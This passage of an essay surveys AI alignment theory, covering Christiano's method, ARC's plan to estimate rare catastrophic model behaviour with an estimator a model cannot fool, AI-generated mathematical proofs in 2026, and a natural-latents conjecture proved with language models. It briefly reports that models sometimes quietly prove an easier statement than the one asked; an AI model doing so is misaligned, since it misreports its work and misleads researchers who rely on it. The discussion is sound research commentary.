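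The method produces a design that has survived many attempts to break it, with or without a proof. If it led to a precise algorithm and nobody could describe how that algorithm might fail, Christiano would build it and see how it worked. He accepted that theorists could go further and argue from concrete premises that no failure is possible, but he expected experiments to increasingly replace theory by that stage. He also expected spending on applied work to far exceed spending on theory, even if the theorists found a very good algorithm.

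Until mid-2017 he thought his own proposal, iterated amplification, in which an AI learns from a human helped by many copies of the AI, might work without big changes. Hard cases then accumulated, such as translating between two languages when the human knows only one of them. By the standard of risk, this is a good record for a theory, because a few sentences of argument were enough to show that the proposal needed changing.

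Christiano started from the assumption that egregious misalignment is an extreme and somewhat strange failure. A critic objected that it is the default result of optimising hard for almost anything. Another reader compared AI to bridges, since most conceivable bridge designs would fall down but the ones engineers build rarely do. The critic answered that nobody had yet sketched the AI equivalent of a bridge that would stand. If no design works in the worst case, Christiano's search will keep producing failure stories, and his method has no rule for when to stop. Christiano admitted relying on an intuition that the failure is preventable.

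Christiano and one of his readers drew different lessons from cryptography. Christiano pointed out that the field began with informal stories about how somebody might learn a secret, and only gradually reached definitions such as semantic security, which roughly requires that an encrypted message reveal nothing useful about its contents. The reader saw cryptography as a reason for pessimism, because attackers have broken systems that came with security proofs. Christiano replied that a theorist could usually describe the attacks such a proof leaves out, and that people mostly don't care enough to close the gaps. If he is right, a proof about AI would also cover only the failures it considers, and users would need to know which ones it omits. For an AI that might cause a catastrophe, somebody would have to put more effort into closing those gaps than people usually do for software.

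Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021. One of its later accounts, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, discusses estimating how often a model will cause a catastrophe. The centre hopes to build an estimator that a model cannot fool, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Testing alone can't provide this estimate for rare events, because if a model misbehaves once in a billion runs, a million test runs have about a one in a thousand chance of showing it.

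The centre's matching sampling principle is roughly the conjecture that an algorithm working from a network's weights can estimate its average behaviour as accurately as running it on random inputs, in about the same time. This is a better milestone than most, because people can compare a proposed algorithm with random sampling on a real network. But the centre's plan also requires a mathematical function, however slow to compute, that scores a model's outputs as good or bad. Writing that function means specifying what counts as good, the step that stopped Soares's imaginary diamond-making machine.

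The usefulness of an impossibility theorem depends on whether anyone wanted to do what it rules out, and on whether its assumptions hold up. Many impossibility results in computer science rest on the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had disproved the hypothesis. If the disproof stands, every theorem of the form "if the hypothesis is true, no fast algorithm exists" remains correct but no longer rules out any algorithm.

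### When AI systems write the proofs

That announcement came at the end of a period in which proofs rapidly became easier to produce. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions with AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that an internal model attempted all ten, and warns that it is hard to establish whether solutions to such problems are correct without expert review. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing open problems.

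On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026), OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and grouped the resulting papers into 372 families. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. But in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until people can use the model and replicate the results.

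Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three papers because of errors. By late November OpenAI had corrected others, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Sutherland expected most of the papers to be right or repairable, but some of the unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

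A Lean proof is strong evidence for the statement written in Lean, but much weaker evidence for the statement a reader has in mind. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code didn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's. The gap between the formal statement and the intended one matters more in agent theory, because the definitions are new and disputed, and the statement is usually the part that critics attack.

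Other mathematicians questioned what the proofs were evidence of. In September, twenty-five of them signed an open letter arguing that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding (quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, 2026). The physicist and mathematician Peter Woit made a similar point in *Slopocalypse* (2026). He thought OpenAI had exploited a weakness in how mathematicians earn credit by collecting as many solved problems as possible. Sutherland wanted the company to publish the problems its model had failed to solve, since 372 families out of roughly 4,000 attempts is a success rate of about 9%. It would be reasonable to ask the same of any research programme that offers theorems as milestones, because few list the conjectures they gave up on.

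A proof used to show that a statement was true, that someone able had worked hard on it, and that they had thought the question worth the effort. Usually, at least one person also understood why the statement was true. A machine-checked proof from a three-hour run shows only that the statement is true. Woit's *AI and Chiral Fermions* (2026) describes a case where the proof is evidence of more than that. GPT-6 Astra led the proof, but the particle theorist Nathaniel Craig chose the problem, which concerned putting the Standard Model of physics on a lattice. He also proposed a strategy and refined it over several rounds with Astra and outside experts.

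### A conjecture about concepts

An example from agent-theoretic research is *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), which is about two agents who make the same predictions about their surroundings but may explain them with different hidden variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent can be sure that its variables are a function of the other's. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice thinks that some numbers come from repeated rolls of a biased die, and Bob predicts the same numbers with a complicated neural network. In a safety setting, Alice could be a person and Bob an AI system. If the person's concepts are guaranteed to have counterparts in the AI, there is more reason to look for them there.

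Suppose a die is either fair or loaded, and somebody rolls it two thousand times. Once we know which it is, we learn nothing more about the second thousand rolls from the first, and either thousand is enough to work out almost certainly whether the die is loaded. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with these two properties, such as "fair or loaded", a deterministic natural latent. If we add an independent coin toss to the variable, we can't work out the coin's result from either batch of rolls, but once we know one batch, the other adds almost nothing to what we know about the variable. The combined variable is a stochastic natural latent. When the conditions hold exactly, it is easy to remove the noise and get a deterministic latent. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that this is also possible when the conditions hold only approximately, with the errors growing by at most a constant factor,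 and in April 2025 they offered a $500 bounty for a proof.

They announced their own proof that August, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They closed the bounty, expected the result to be foundational for nearly all their later work on the subject, and wrote the September paper around it. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood later found that one step was invalid, so the theorem had changed its discoverers' plans without having been proved. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) explains that the error in that step could be unlimited, and guesses that an automated prover might settle the conjecture within a year or two.

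The automated proof took seven months. In August 2026 Lorell published a Lean proof after about a month of directing language models. He declined to write it out in prose because it was too ugly to read. One researcher had written a separate Lean version of the conjecture before the proof appeared, and the proof also worked for that version. Checking a proof against a separately written statement is about the best protection available against a model quietly proving something easier, which some people working with these systems had seen happen.

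The constant in the new proof was 1,771, compared with 9 in the failed proof. The theory measures errors in bits, and in the die example, "fair or loaded" carries at most one bit. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, the theorem guarantees a deterministic one with an error of at most 1.771 bits. But a variable that is always blank already has an error of at most about one bit, so the guarantee is trivial. Other people, also using AI, soon reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96, which lowers the guaranteed bound to 0.096 bits. Numerical tests suggest that the true value is around 2.

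Lorell hopes that a proof with a constant close to the true one would show why the theorem holds, whereas a very loose bound may depend on tricks that explain nothing. One person who had extended the proof said he had spent many tokens on the problem without thinking it especially important for the wider programme, although the 2025 announcement had called it the programme's bottleneck. The new proof doesn't settle whether two observations always have a largest variable that each of them nearly determines, which was the subject of a second bounty in May 2025.

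Proofs that take little effort may be most useful for revising models. The same theorist would have preferred a stronger theorem, in which removing the noise never leaves the two observations more dependent than before. A reader posted a counterexample from Claude Opus 5. It uses a fair coin X, a copy Y that is sometimes wrong, and a noisy variable that shows X's value 1% of the time and is otherwise blank. A variable that is always blank leaves X and Y slightly more dependent than the noisy one does, so it isn't allowed, and every other noise-free variable has at least 100 times the noisy one's error. Lowering the 1% makes this ratio as large as we like, so no constant can bound it. The theorist accepted the counterexample and started on a weaker version of the theorem.

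Turner's critics needed long exchanges to find the environments where his theorems fail, and Thorstad's Dreamland came years after the original paper. A theorist can now ask an AI model for such cases before publishing, and could report how many reasonable versions of the formal model the conclusion holds in.
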